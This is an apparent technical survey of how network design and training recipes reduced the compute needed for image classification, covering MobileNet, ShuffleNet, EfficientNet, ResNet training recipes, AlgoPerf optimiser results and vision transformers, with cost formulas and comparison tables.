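*SqueezeNet* (2016) describes a network that matches AlexNet's accuracy with one-fiftieth of the weights (1.2 million against 60 million). Each block reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 filters, then increases it with a mix of 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters. The weights take up 4.8 megabytes, or 0.47 after compression, compared with AlexNet's 240. A network this small is easy to send to a car or fit on a chip with little memory. Its designers say in *Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful* (2017) that they first measured only model size.

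SqueezeNet's 50-fold reduction in weights from AlexNet did not bring a matching reduction in operations. *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains* (2021), which used two versions of SqueezeNet, notes that version 1.1 needs 2.4 times less computation than version 1.0, with only 12,000 fewer weights, or about 1%. Hernandez and Brown counted 0.36 billion multiply-adds per image for version 1.1, so version 1.0 must need about 0.86 billion, which is more than AlexNet needs.

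SqueezeNet 1.1 used half as many operations per image as AlexNet but took 53 epochs to match its accuracy. Of the networks in the compute table, only AlexNet needed more epochs.

### MobileNet: separating the two jobs of a convolution

An ordinary convolution combines values from neighbouring positions and mixes channels in one step. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a network for phones that does these in separate layers, a design called a depthwise separable convolution. In the depthwise layer, each filter combines neighbouring positions within a single channel. A pointwise layer of 1 × 1 filters then mixes the channels at each position.

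The saving follows from the formula for the cost of a convolution, with a grid F positions wide, filters K wide, M input channels and N output channels:

ordinary convolution = F² × K² × M × N

depthwise layer = F² × K² × M

pointwise layer = F² × M × N

Adding the last two and dividing by the first gives

cost ratio = (F²K²M + F²MN) / (F²K²MN) = 1/N + 1/K²

With 3 × 3 filters and 256 output channels, the ratio is 1/256 + 1/9 = 0.115, so the separable version needs about 8.7 times less computation. The grid size and the number of input channels cancel out. For 3 × 3 filters, the reduction can approach a factor of 9 but never reach it, while for larger filters it can be much greater. *MobileNetV2* (2018) reports an 8- to 9-fold reduction in practice, with only a small loss of accuracy.

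*A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that MobileNet has two settings, one that reduces the number of channels in every layer and another that reduces the image resolution.

At full size, MobileNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.6 times less training compute than GoogLeNet. Separable convolutions may not account for all of this reduction. MobileNet also normalises the output of each of its 28 convolutional layers, according to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021).

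### ShuffleNet: grouped convolutions and channel shuffle

The pointwise layer accounts for almost all the computation in a separable convolution. In the example with 256 output channels, it performs 97% of the operations. ShuffleNet, also published in 2017, was therefore designed to reduce the computation in that layer.

They divided the channels into groups and let each 1 × 1 filter use only the channels in its own group. With three groups, each filter has a third as many inputs, so the layer needs a third as much compute. But information can no longer pass between groups, and stacking several such layers would in effect split the network into three separate, narrower networks.

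The channel shuffle prevents this by reordering the channels between layers. For example, if nine channels start in the groups 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9, the shuffle regroups them as 1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9, so each group in the next layer receives one channel from every earlier group. The shuffle needs no arithmetic, although the chip may have to move the numbers in memory.

ShuffleNet needed a quarter of MobileNet's operations per image but more than twice as many epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so its total training compute was a little over half of MobileNet's. A phone only runs the trained network, so it benefits from the full fourfold reduction in operations.

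### MobileNetV2: inverted residuals

ResNet-50's blocks are wide at the ends and narrow in the middle because ordinary 3 × 3 filters take too much compute to apply to many channels. Depthwise filters take much less, so MobileNetV2 reverses this shape. A 1 × 1 layer expands a small number of channels, depthwise 3 × 3 filters process the wide version, and another 1 × 1 layer shrinks it again. The shortcut joins the narrow ends, which is why the block is called an inverted residual. MobileNetV2 omits the usual step of setting negative values to zero at the narrow output, because that would destroy too much information when there are few channels.

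Suppose a block has a 56 × 56 grid and expands 24 channels to 144. It needs

56² × (24 × 144 + 3² × 144 + 144 × 24) = 26 million multiply-adds.

An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with 144 channels in and out would need 585 million.

MobileNetV2 needed about 40% fewer operations per image than the first MobileNet, but it took more epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so total training compute fell by only about a sixth. Tan and Le later used MobileNetV2's building block in EfficientNet.

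### EfficientNet: architecture search and compound scaling

In 2019, Tan and Le used an automated search to find a small baseline network, EfficientNet-b0, and then worked out a rule for enlarging it.

A designer can enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding channels (width) or using larger images (resolution). Doubling the depth roughly doubles the compute. Doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples it, because most layers then have twice as many channels both in and out. Doubling the height and width of the images also quadruples it. Tan and Le found that increasing only one of the three soon brings little benefit. A larger image, for example, contains more detail, but the network needs more layers and channels to use that detail. Compound scaling therefore increases all three in fixed proportions.

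Tan and Le's proportions for each step were 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution, which multiplies the cost by

1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92

or roughly two. Two steps multiply the depth by 1.44, the width by 1.21 and the resolution by 1.32, so a 224-pixel image becomes 296 pixels wide, and the cost rises 3.7-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also used the rule in reverse to shrink ResNet-50 by two steps, which should cut it from 3.86 billion multiply-adds per image to about 1.05 billion. The smaller network reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less training compute than ResNet-50. That is less than the expected 3.7-fold saving per image, so it must have needed more epochs, roughly 14 instead of 8.

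EfficientNet-b0 is the network that compound scaling starts from, so the scaling rule did not directly produce its record in the compute table. ShuffleNet v2 needed 1.8 times as much training compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-b0 used 2.8 times as many operations per image, but it took 4 epochs instead of 20. Compound scaling matters more for the larger versions, where Hernandez and Brown read Tan and Le's results as showing gains of five-fold or more over simpler ways of enlarging a network.

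### How much each idea contributed

Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold gain to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, architecture search and appropriate scaling. By sparsity they meant replacing dense connections between channels with fewer ones, as ShuffleNet's groups do. They put rough numbers on some of these:

- GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credited it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain.
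- ShuffleNet v2's gain was 25-fold. Dividing by 4.3 leaves 5.8 for normalisation and residual connections.
- EfficientNet-b0's further 1.8-fold gain went to architecture search.
- Resizing ResNet-50 gave a 2.1-fold gain, which they took as a measure of appropriate scaling.

The first three factors multiply to about 45, which accounts for the whole gain without the factor of 2.1 from scaling. If a similar factor of ShuffleNet v2's gain came from being the right size, only about 2.8 remains for normalisation and residual connections together. Using the 14-fold figure from the batch normalisation paper increases the discrepancy, because 4.3 × 14 × 2.1 × 1.8 is about 230, five times the total gain, even without residual connections.

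The factors can't simply be multiplied together, because the ideas interact. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, and it learned nothing. They suspected it would have needed carefully chosen starting weights. On that evidence, all of ShuffleNet's gain depends on normalisation, so the gain can't be divided between the two. The saving from an idea also depends on what the network already has. Normalisation may save a great deal of compute in a network that is otherwise hard to train, and less in one that already has shortcuts.

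Attributing the gains properly would require an ablation study, in which researchers remove each feature, alone and in combination, and retrain the network at a fixed size. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations. Hernandez and Brown ran some ablations but relied mainly on indirect evidence, including what the designers credited. They point out that designers have an incentive to emphasise what is new in their work.

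The role of sparsity looks particularly uncertain. Szegedy and colleagues warned that GoogLeNet's success might not be due to its design principles. GoogLeNet also used more operations per image than AlexNet, so sparsity can have helped only indirectly, by making a deeper network practical. Attributing the 1.8-fold gain to architecture search is also uncertain, because EfficientNet-b0 differs from ShuffleNet v2 in its blocks, size and training settings as well as in how its designers found it. The resizing result is more certain because Hernandez and Brown changed only the size of one network.

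### Operations saved and time saved

Depthwise convolutions tend to reduce running time by less than they reduce the number of operations, because they do little arithmetic with each number they fetch from memory. On a 112 × 112 grid with 32 input and 32 output channels, an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution does about 142 multiply-adds for every number it reads or writes, while a depthwise one does 4.5.

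Szegedy and colleagues warned in 2014 that irregular sparse calculations would not save time even with 100 times fewer operations, because looking up scattered numbers in memory would take too long. So they built GoogLeNet from dense blocks.

EfficientNetV2, Tan and Le's 2021 successor to EfficientNet, put ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions back into the early layers, in place of a 1 × 1 expansion followed by depthwise filters. This increased the number of operations, which would count against the network in a ranking by operation count, but it made training faster because ordinary convolutions make better use of modern chips. The later layers kept depthwise filters because they have so many channels that ordinary convolutions would take too much computation.

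Measurements from October 2026 show how large the mismatch can be. For *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) trained seven networks for 40 epochs on the same 10,000 ImageNet images, using two Nvidia P100 GPUs. They counted a multiply-add as two operations. The table shows five of the networks, with average power calculated from energy and time. The two ViT networks are vision transformers, which use attention to compare patches of an image, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network from 2022.

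| Network | Operations per image (billions) | Training time (seconds) | Energy (kWh) | Average power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.11 | 3,847 | 0.137 | 128 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.77 | 7,858 | 0.457 | 209 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.73 | 9,935 | 0.833 | 302 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.91 | 38,304 | 2.579 | 242 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.70 | 32,680 | 3.026 | 333 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 need almost the same number of operations, but ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy and took nearly four times as long. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to ConvNeXt-Tiny's 7 × 7 depthwise filters, which leave the GPU idle while data loads. ViT-B/32 consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs run efficiently.

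ViT-B/32 performed 11 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B0, but it took only 26% longer to train and used only 1.8 times as much energy. This bears directly on the 44-fold result, because most of EfficientNet-B0's advantage in operations did not translate into faster training on this hardware.

Across all seven networks, operations and energy were still strongly correlated (r = 0.85), so operation counts are a useful guide to energy use over a wide range. The individual ratios are less certain because Cortes and colleagues trained each network only once. MobileNetV3-Small processed only about 100 training images a second, which suggests that loading images or checking accuracy took up much of the time for the smallest networks. The P100 also has less memory bandwidth than newer GPUs, where they expect the penalty for depthwise filters to be smaller.

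### Whether design search still pays

The compute needed to search for network designs fell sharply soon after the first attempts. Wu reports a method that needed 421 times less compute than earlier searches to find competitive networks. The method trains one large network that contains all the candidate blocks, instead of training candidates separately, and uses gradients to learn which block to keep at each position. It also found different networks for different devices, which makes sense when the fastest design depends on the chip.

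By 2019, designers had already removed most of the obvious waste, so a search that used less compute would not necessarily find large savings. Separable convolutions had cut the compute for a 3 × 3 layer almost ninefold, a saving that could be made only once. EfficientNet-b0's gain over ShuffleNet v2 was much smaller, at 1.8-fold.

Language models now allow a more open-ended search, because they can rewrite a network's code instead of choosing from a fixed list of blocks. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) describes an agent that worked on a vision transformer for about ten weeks. The agent proposed a change, edited the code, trained the network and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It ran roughly 100 experiments, using about 2,400 GPU-hours.

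In Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments, the system raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. About 80% of that gain came from its first change, which added a standard component that the weak starting network lacked. On ImageNet, it started with a network it had already refined, and 18 experiments produced two accepted changes that raised top-1 accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The final network classified 130 more of the 50,000 validation images correctly, but the number of weights grew from 22.15 million to 26.57 million. Safdar and Saadeldin did not measure the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, so the result does not show a gain in efficiency.

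It is also weak evidence that good designs have run out. The agent had to work with a form of attention that Safdar and Saadeldin chose partly because it was unfamiliar, and it could run only one experiment at a time. The rule of keeping only immediate improvements pushed it towards small changes. Although it wrote in its notes that it should try something different, it followed its best ImageNet result with five variations on the same idea, all of which failed. Safdar and Saadeldin concluded that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability.

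They also trained the starting network for 300 epochs instead of 100, without changing its design. Its accuracy rose from 77.65% to 79.00%, five times the improvement from all 18 design experiments, though at three times the training compute.

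## The same network with better training methods

Longer training also explains much of the improvement in the best-known retraining of an old network. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, from 76.1% to 80.4% without changing the network. The 80.4% run needed almost seven times as many operations as the 76.1% run, so it did not clearly improve algorithmic efficiency. A shorter recipe from the same paper clearly did, because it reached 78.1% with about 43% fewer operations than the 76.1% run.

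### Seven recipes for ResNet-50

A training recipe covers everything about a run except the network: the number of epochs, the image size, the learning-rate schedule, how the images are altered, and the optimiser, which updates the weights. Wightman and colleagues developed three main recipes, A1 to A3, and four alternatives with other optimisers. They compared the recipes with PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 and tested every version on 224-pixel images.

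| Recipe | Epochs | Training image width (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy | Training compute relative to PyTorch's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 90 | 224 | 76.1% | 1 |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 80.4% | 6.7 |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 78.1% | 0.57 |
| B | 600 | 224 | 79.4% | 6.7 |
| C.1 | 800 | 224 | 79.8% | 8.9 |
| C.2 | 800 | 224 | 80.0% | 8.9 |
| D | 600 | 224 | 79.8% | 6.7 |

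The last column follows from the epochs and image sizes. Operations per image grow with the area of the image, so the figure for A3 is

(100 / 90) × (160 / 224)² = 0.57

Six of the seven recipes used more compute to reach higher accuracy. They might have passed 76.1% early in training, but the published tables give only final accuracies, and the learning rate is still high at epoch 90 of a 600-epoch schedule. The exception, A3, beat PyTorch's accuracy with 0.57 times the compute, so the efficiency gain at 76.1% is at least 1.8-fold. The extra two percentage points can't be due to chance, because when Wightman and colleagues ran A2 with 100 different random seeds, all the results fell between 79.50% and 79.98%.

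The gain is larger at a higher accuracy target, because the old recipe needs a bigger network to reach it. PyTorch's ResNet-152 reached 78.3%, about the same as ResNet-50 with A3, but it uses 11.6 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. Assuming ResNet-152 was also trained for 90 epochs, A3 reached roughly the same accuracy with a fifth of the training compute.

A3 raised ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.4% to 79.8%, but lowered ResNet-34's from 73.3% to 73.0% and ResNet-18's from 69.8% to 68.2%. Its smaller images halved the arithmetic, but ResNet-50's training time fell by less than half. At A2's speed, 100 epochs of ResNet-50 would take about 18 hours on four GPUs, and A3 took 15. For ResNet-152, the same comparison gives 15 hours at A2's speed and 9 with A3, so something other than arithmetic, perhaps loading the images, was probably slowing ResNet-50's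 training.

### What goes into a modern recipe

In a 600-epoch run, the network trains on every photograph 600 times and could memorise the labels. Most of the newer training methods make memorisation harder.

Data augmentation alters each image every time the network sees it. Older recipes crop the picture at random and sometimes mirror it. RandAugment adds randomly chosen distortions, such as shifts, shears and colour changes. Two other methods combine images. Mixup blends two photographs pixel by pixel, so that each new pixel is

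λ × (pixel from the first image) + (1 − λ) × (pixel from the second image)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another.

The usual loss requires the probabilities of all the categories to add up to 1, so an even blend of a strawberry and a container ship would be labeled as half of each. Wightman and colleagues instead treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question and marked both as present. Switching A2 back to the usual loss lowered its accuracy by at least half a percentage point.

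Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct category from 1 to, say, 0.9, which discourages extreme confidence. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen blocks during training, and the shortcuts carry the signal past them. Weight decay was already part of the older training recipes, but its best strength depends on the other techniques used.

Two more ingredients reduce the noise from individual updates. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights over many steps and uses it for testing. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero:

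rate at step t = ½ × starting rate × (1 + cos(πt / T))

where T is the total number of steps. Hernandez and Brown's smoothed schedule had a similar effect.

Several of these ingredients help only in long runs. Stochastic depth raised A1's accuracy from 79.94% to 80.38%, but the same setting lowered A3's from 78.06% to 77.57%. Label smoothing helped slightly at 600 epochs and hurt at 300. Wightman and colleagues note that stochastic depth slows early training, as does repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image in the same batch. A recipe with the best final accuracy could therefore be a poor choice for reaching AlexNet-level accuracy, which most of Hernandez and Brown's networks passed within 20 epochs.

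Early accuracy is also much noisier than final accuracy. At epoch 100 of the 300-epoch A2 recipe, runs that differed only in random seed were up to 10 percentage points apart. A single run of a recipe like this would give an unreliable count of the epochs needed to reach a low accuracy target.

### Separating training from architecture

In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues started with ResNet-200, a 200-layer ResNet, on 256-pixel images and made one change after another to measure how much each added to accuracy. Each accuracy figure is the average of two runs.

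| Change, added to all those above it | Type | Top-1 accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, 90 epochs | Starting point | 79.0% | |
| Cosine schedule | Training | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs | Training | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Weight averaging | Training | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing | Training | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth | Training | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| RandAugment | Training | 81.0% | +0.4 |
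| Dropout in the last layer | Training | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Weaker weight decay | Training | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | Architecture | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D | Architecture | 83.4% | +0.5 |

Squeeze-and-excitation rescales each channel using averages taken over the whole image. ResNet-D makes small changes to the first layers and to the layers that reduce spatial resolution. These two design changes added 1.2 points of accuracy, and the training changes added 3.2, almost three-quarters of the total gain.

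The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are added. Weaker weight decay gained 1.5 points because the network already had several other protections against memorisation. In a separate test on ResNet-50 without those protections, the same reduction in weight decay lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. With RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout in place, it raised accuracy by 0.5 points.

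Going from 90 to 350 epochs multiplied the training compute by 3.9. Longer training lowered accuracy on its own but raised it when combined with the other changes. Only the cosine schedule improved accuracy at the original compute, by 0.3 points. Bello and colleagues did not repeat the later steps at 90 epochs, so their table shows how to use more compute well, but not how much compute the recipe would save at 79.0%.

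They also found that the best shape for a network depends on how long it trains. In 10-epoch runs, adding channels gave better accuracy for a given speed than adding layers, but in 350-epoch runs adding layers was clearly better. The best design in short runs, such as those that stop at AlexNet-level accuracy, may therefore not be the best after full training.

EfficientNet still needed fewer operations than a better-trained ResNet of the same accuracy. Bello and colleagues matched EfficientNet-B6's 84.0% accuracy by combining their training recipe with the two design changes and a new way of enlarging ResNets. Their network needed 1.8 times as many operations per image, but each training step was 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips.

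### AlgoPerf's ImageNet tasks

Wightman and colleagues changed the optimiser, the images and the number of epochs together. AlgoPerf, which fixes the networks and the hardware, isolates the optimiser and the settings that go with it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) includes two ImageNet tasks, one with ResNet-50 and one with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer that cuts images into 16-pixel patches. Entrants can adjust label smoothing and weight decay, but not the augmentation. Both tasks use crops and mirror images, and the transformer task adds RandAugment and mixup. AlgoPerf therefore can't measure savings like A3's, which come partly from smaller images.

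To set the accuracy targets, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings for each of four optimisers, retrained the best combination 20 times and took the median. The targets are 77.4% top-1 for ResNet-50 and 77.3% for the transformer. SGD with momentum, the basic method that Hernandez and Brown used, did best on ResNet-50. Its error was 22.5%, compared with 22.7% for NAdamW and 23.0% for AdamW, two newer optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. The choice of optimiser mattered much more on the transformer, where NAdamW had an error of 22.5% and SGD with momentum 24.5%.

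The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports results on eight tasks, most of them outside image classification. In one track, entrants could try five settings per task and were scored on the fastest. Distributed Shampoo won, with about 28% less training time on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. In the other track, entries had to work without tuning for the task, and Schedule-Free AdamW won with about 8% less training time than that track's baseline.

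These averages include very different results on the two ImageNet tasks. Shampoo trained the transformer 2.1 times as fast as the baseline, using 43% of the time budget instead of 91%. On ResNet-50, neither reached the target reliably. Generalized Adam was the only entry that did, and it used 97% of the budget. When calculating the averages, Kasimbeg and colleagues treated a failed run as if it had finished just after the deadline, so ResNet-50 counted as a tie between Shampoo and the baseline.

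Shampoo works on whole matrices of weights. AdamW scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its own gradients, which ignores how the gradients of different weights vary together. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, Shampoo keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and updates the weights by

W ← W − α × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

where α is the learning rate. Computing these matrix roots is expensive, so the winning entry did it only once every 100 steps. It also took the length of each layer's step from Adam and only the direction from Shampoo. Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Shampoo*, found that without this borrowed step length, Shampoo with such infrequent updates did worse than AdamW at every setting they tried on a small subset of ImageNet. They traced the problem to outdated and badly scaled estimates of gradient size, and showed that correcting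 these at every step makes the borrowing unnecessary.

AlgoPerf measures time, so the 2.1-fold speedup is not directly comparable with an efficiency gain measured in operations. Shampoo does extra arithmetic at each step but makes up for it by needing fewer steps.

### The 2026 AlgoPerf results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* describes the next round, which covered only the track without tuning and had 13 entries and nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first overall, but it reached neither ImageNet target. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target, and four reached the transformer target. The fastest, a version of NAdamW, took 75% of the time budget.

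Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the falling learning rate with averaging, so the length of the run doesn't have to be known in advance. It updates one set of weights, keeps a running average of them for testing, and calculates gradients at a point between the two. The original version caused problems on ResNet-50 because it collected batch-normalisation averages at the in-between point, and these did not match the averaged weights used for testing. The updated version recalculates them at the averaged weights every third step. This made training on ResNet-50 stable, but the network was still not accurate enough.

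Software also affected the image results. All four entries that reached the transformer target used JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. Each training step in the PyTorch entries, including the overall winner, took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as in the JAX baseline on the transformer, and 2.4 to 2.8 times as long on ResNet-50.

When the organisers relaxed every target by 10%, the ResNet-50 target fell from 77.4% to 69.7%. The JAX version of the updated Schedule-Free AdamW reached this lower target in 11% of the time budget, nearly four times as fast as the older NAdamW baseline, which took 43%. However, the same Schedule-Free entry failed to reach the original target within the full budget.

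### Building a wide network from narrow ones

A 2026 method reduces the operations in a training run by starting with smaller networks. Henry, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Block-Diagonal Coupling for Resource-Efficient Training of Vision Models*, train two networks with half the width of the final one, then combine each pair of weight matrices M₁ and M₂ into a larger matrix:

M = [ M₁ 0 ; 0 M₂ ]

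Because of the zeros, the two halves exchange no information at first. Further training fills in the connections between them. Each narrow network can itself start from a pair of still narrower ones.

The saving comes from the cost of width. Halving the number of channels cuts the operations per image to about a quarter, so an epoch for both narrow networks costs half as much as an epoch for the wide one. For ResNet-50D, which is ResNet-50 with the ResNet-D changes, a forward pass takes 8.7 billion FLOPs at full width and 2.2 billion at half width. Henry and colleagues trained two narrow networks for 22 epochs each and the wide one for 44, instead of the usual 90:

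(2 × 22 × 2.2 + 44 × 8.7) / (90 × 8.7) = 0.61

This reached 77.32% accuracy. Starting from eight networks of one-eighth width reached 77.55% with the same compute. Standard training reached 77.79%. On DeiT-Base, a vision transformer with its own training recipe, the method used 37.7% fewer operations than standard training and reached 81.93% accuracy, compared with 81.8%. GPU time fell by only 21.8%, mainly because the narrow networks ran one after another.

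Both results are savings of about 1.6-fold, but the evidence for ResNet-50D is weaker. Henry and colleagues compared their method with a full 90-epoch run and did not report the accuracy of standard training after 55 epochs, which would use the same compute as their method. Some of the saving may therefore come simply from stopping earlier. For DeiT-Base, they trained the baseline for different lengths, and their method still did better.

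Wightman and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-50D, with an older recipe, A3, and got 78.7% accuracy. That is 1.1 points more than Henry and colleagues' best result, with slightly less compute. The two approaches could in principle be combined.

### Old networks with new recipes, and the reverse

Comparing EfficientNet-B0 with ResNet-50 shows how much the training recipe can change an estimate of past efficiency gains. The compute figures below use accuracies and operation counts from Wightman and colleagues, and the 350 epochs that Bello and colleagues give for EfficientNet's original training.

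| Network and recipe | Top-1 accuracy | Training compute relative to ResNet-50 with PyTorch's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 76.1% | 1 |
| ResNet-50, A3 | 78.1% | 0.57 |
| EfficientNet-B0, original | 77.1% | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet-B0, A1 | 77.0% | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0, A3 | 73.0% | 0.06 |

When each network was trained with the recipe of its time, EfficientNet-B0 was one point more accurate than ResNet-50, which used 2.6 times as much compute. Trained with the 2021 recipe, ResNet-50 is one point more accurate than EfficientNet-B0 and uses only 1.5 times as much compute. At this level of accuracy, much of the apparent progress in network design between 2015 and 2019 disappears. EfficientNet-B0 did not improve with the A1 recipe, probably because its original recipe was already long and well tuned.

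Training an old network with a new recipe shows how much its design held it back, but it understates total progress. Training a 2015 network with A3, for example, credits 2015 with methods from 2021. Training a modern network with an unsuitable recipe also understates progress, because it lowers the modern network's accuracy. A small vision transformer that reached 79.8% with DeiT's recipe reached only 73.8% with A3.

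Even when two networks are trained with the same recipe, the choice of recipe can determine which one is more accurate. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer with about as many weights. With the ResNet-50 recipe, ResNet-50 reached 79.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 79.6%. With the DeiT-S recipe, DeiT-S reached 80.4% and ResNet-50 reached 79.2%.

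An estimate of total progress should therefore pair each network with the best training recipe available at the time, and an estimate of progress in design should tune a recipe for each network. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain falls between the two. They gave every network they retrained except AlexNet a smooth learning-rate schedule, but used none of the newer augmentation methods. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude re-implementations, which keeps later recipes out of earlier results but means that every data point combines the effects of design and training.

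## Vision transformers and convolutional networks at equal compute

The efficiency gains up to 2019 came from convolutional networks. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images and found that it matched ResNets with two to four times less pre-training compute. But the ResNets were a 2015 design, and both kinds of network were trained on 300 million private images. Newer convolutional networks have since roughly matched transformers at large scale. When networks are trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the ranking depends heavily on the training recipe, and nothing suggests that transformers have reduced the compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy.

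### How a vision transformer works

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into the patch's embedding, a list of D numbers (also 768 in ViT-Base). The network adds to this a learned position embedding that differs for each place in the grid. It also puts a "class token" at the front of the sequence, and the final classifier uses only that token's output.

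The embeddings then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between patches, and a small two-layer network that processes each patch separately. Shortcuts like those in ResNet add each step's input to its output.

For attention, three learned matrices turn each embedding into a query q, a key k and a value v. The computer compares the query of patch i with the key of every patch j, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

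aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys. The output for patch i is the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. ViT-Base runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices, and another matrix combines the results.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, point out that depthwise convolution, like self-attention, is a weighted sum over positions. Its weights cover a small neighbourhood, depend only on the offset between two positions and stay the same for every image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Attention weights span the whole image and depend on its content, so a ViT's attention step drops both assumptions. Its position embeddings also start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, which the model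 has to learn in training.

Vision transformers learn much of this structure during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches had similar position embeddings. Some attention heads in the first layers focused on nearby patches, as a convolution does, while others used most of the image. Removing position embeddings lowered accuracy in one ImageNet test from 64.2% to 61.4%, so the network could still classify many images from an unordered collection of patches.

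### The cost of attention

For N patches and embeddings of length D, one layer needs

multiply-adds = 12 × N × D² + 2 × N² × D

The first term covers the arithmetic on individual patches. The attention step uses four D × D matrices, and the small network uses two larger ones to expand each embedding to 4D numbers and shrink it again. The second term covers comparing every pair of patches and adding up the values. This term grows with the square of the number of patches, so doubling an image's width and height multiplies the term by 16.

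ViT-Base's 12 layers and initial embedding need 17.6 billion multiply-adds for a 224-pixel image. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) lists the same figure. The part of attention that grows with the square of the number of tokens, N, accounts for N / (N + 6D) of the multiply-adds in each layer, where D is the embedding width. That share is 4% at 224 pixels, 11% at 384 and 58% at 1,280.

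Methods that avoid the quadratic term therefore save little computation on ordinary ImageNet images. *Vision-TTT* (Kong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced attention with a method whose computation grows in proportion to N. At 1,280 pixels, its smallest model needed 79% fewer operations than a small ViT and ran 4.7 times as fast. At 224 pixels, it needed slightly more operations than the ViT, 1.4 billion against 1.3 billion.

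### Pre-training on JFT-300M

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their networks on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images in about 18,000 categories. They then fine-tuned each network by training it briefly on a smaller benchmark such as ImageNet-1k.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reported a controlled comparison of 18 training runs, covering seven ResNets, six vision transformers (ViTs) and five hybrids that fed the output of a ResNet into a transformer. Each was trained on JFT-300M for 7 or 14 epochs. Seven epochs is 2.1 billion images, as many as in 1,650 epochs of ImageNet-1k. The ViTs needed two to four times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets.

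The table pairs entries with nearly equal average accuracy over ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet photographs and a set of flower photographs. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the letter after the hyphen gives the model's size (Base, Large or Huge) and the number gives the patch width in pixels. ResNet-152x2 has 152 layers and twice the usual number of channels. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations, counting a multiply-add as two operations.

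| Transformer / ResNet | Average accuracy | ImageNet top-1 | Pre-training compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 / ResNet-152x1 | 92.5% / 92.4% | 80.7% / 81.9% | 55 / 141 | 2.6-fold |
| ViT-B/16 / ResNet-152x2, 7 epochs | 94.1% / 94.0% | 84.2% / 85.0% | 224 / 563 | 2.5-fold |
| ViT-L/32 / ResNet-152x2, 14 epochs | 94.3% / 94.2% | 84.4% / 85.6% | 196 / 1,126 | 5.7-fold |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs / ResNet-200x3 | 95.1% / 95.1% | 86.3% / 87.2% | 783 / 3,306 | 4.2-fold |

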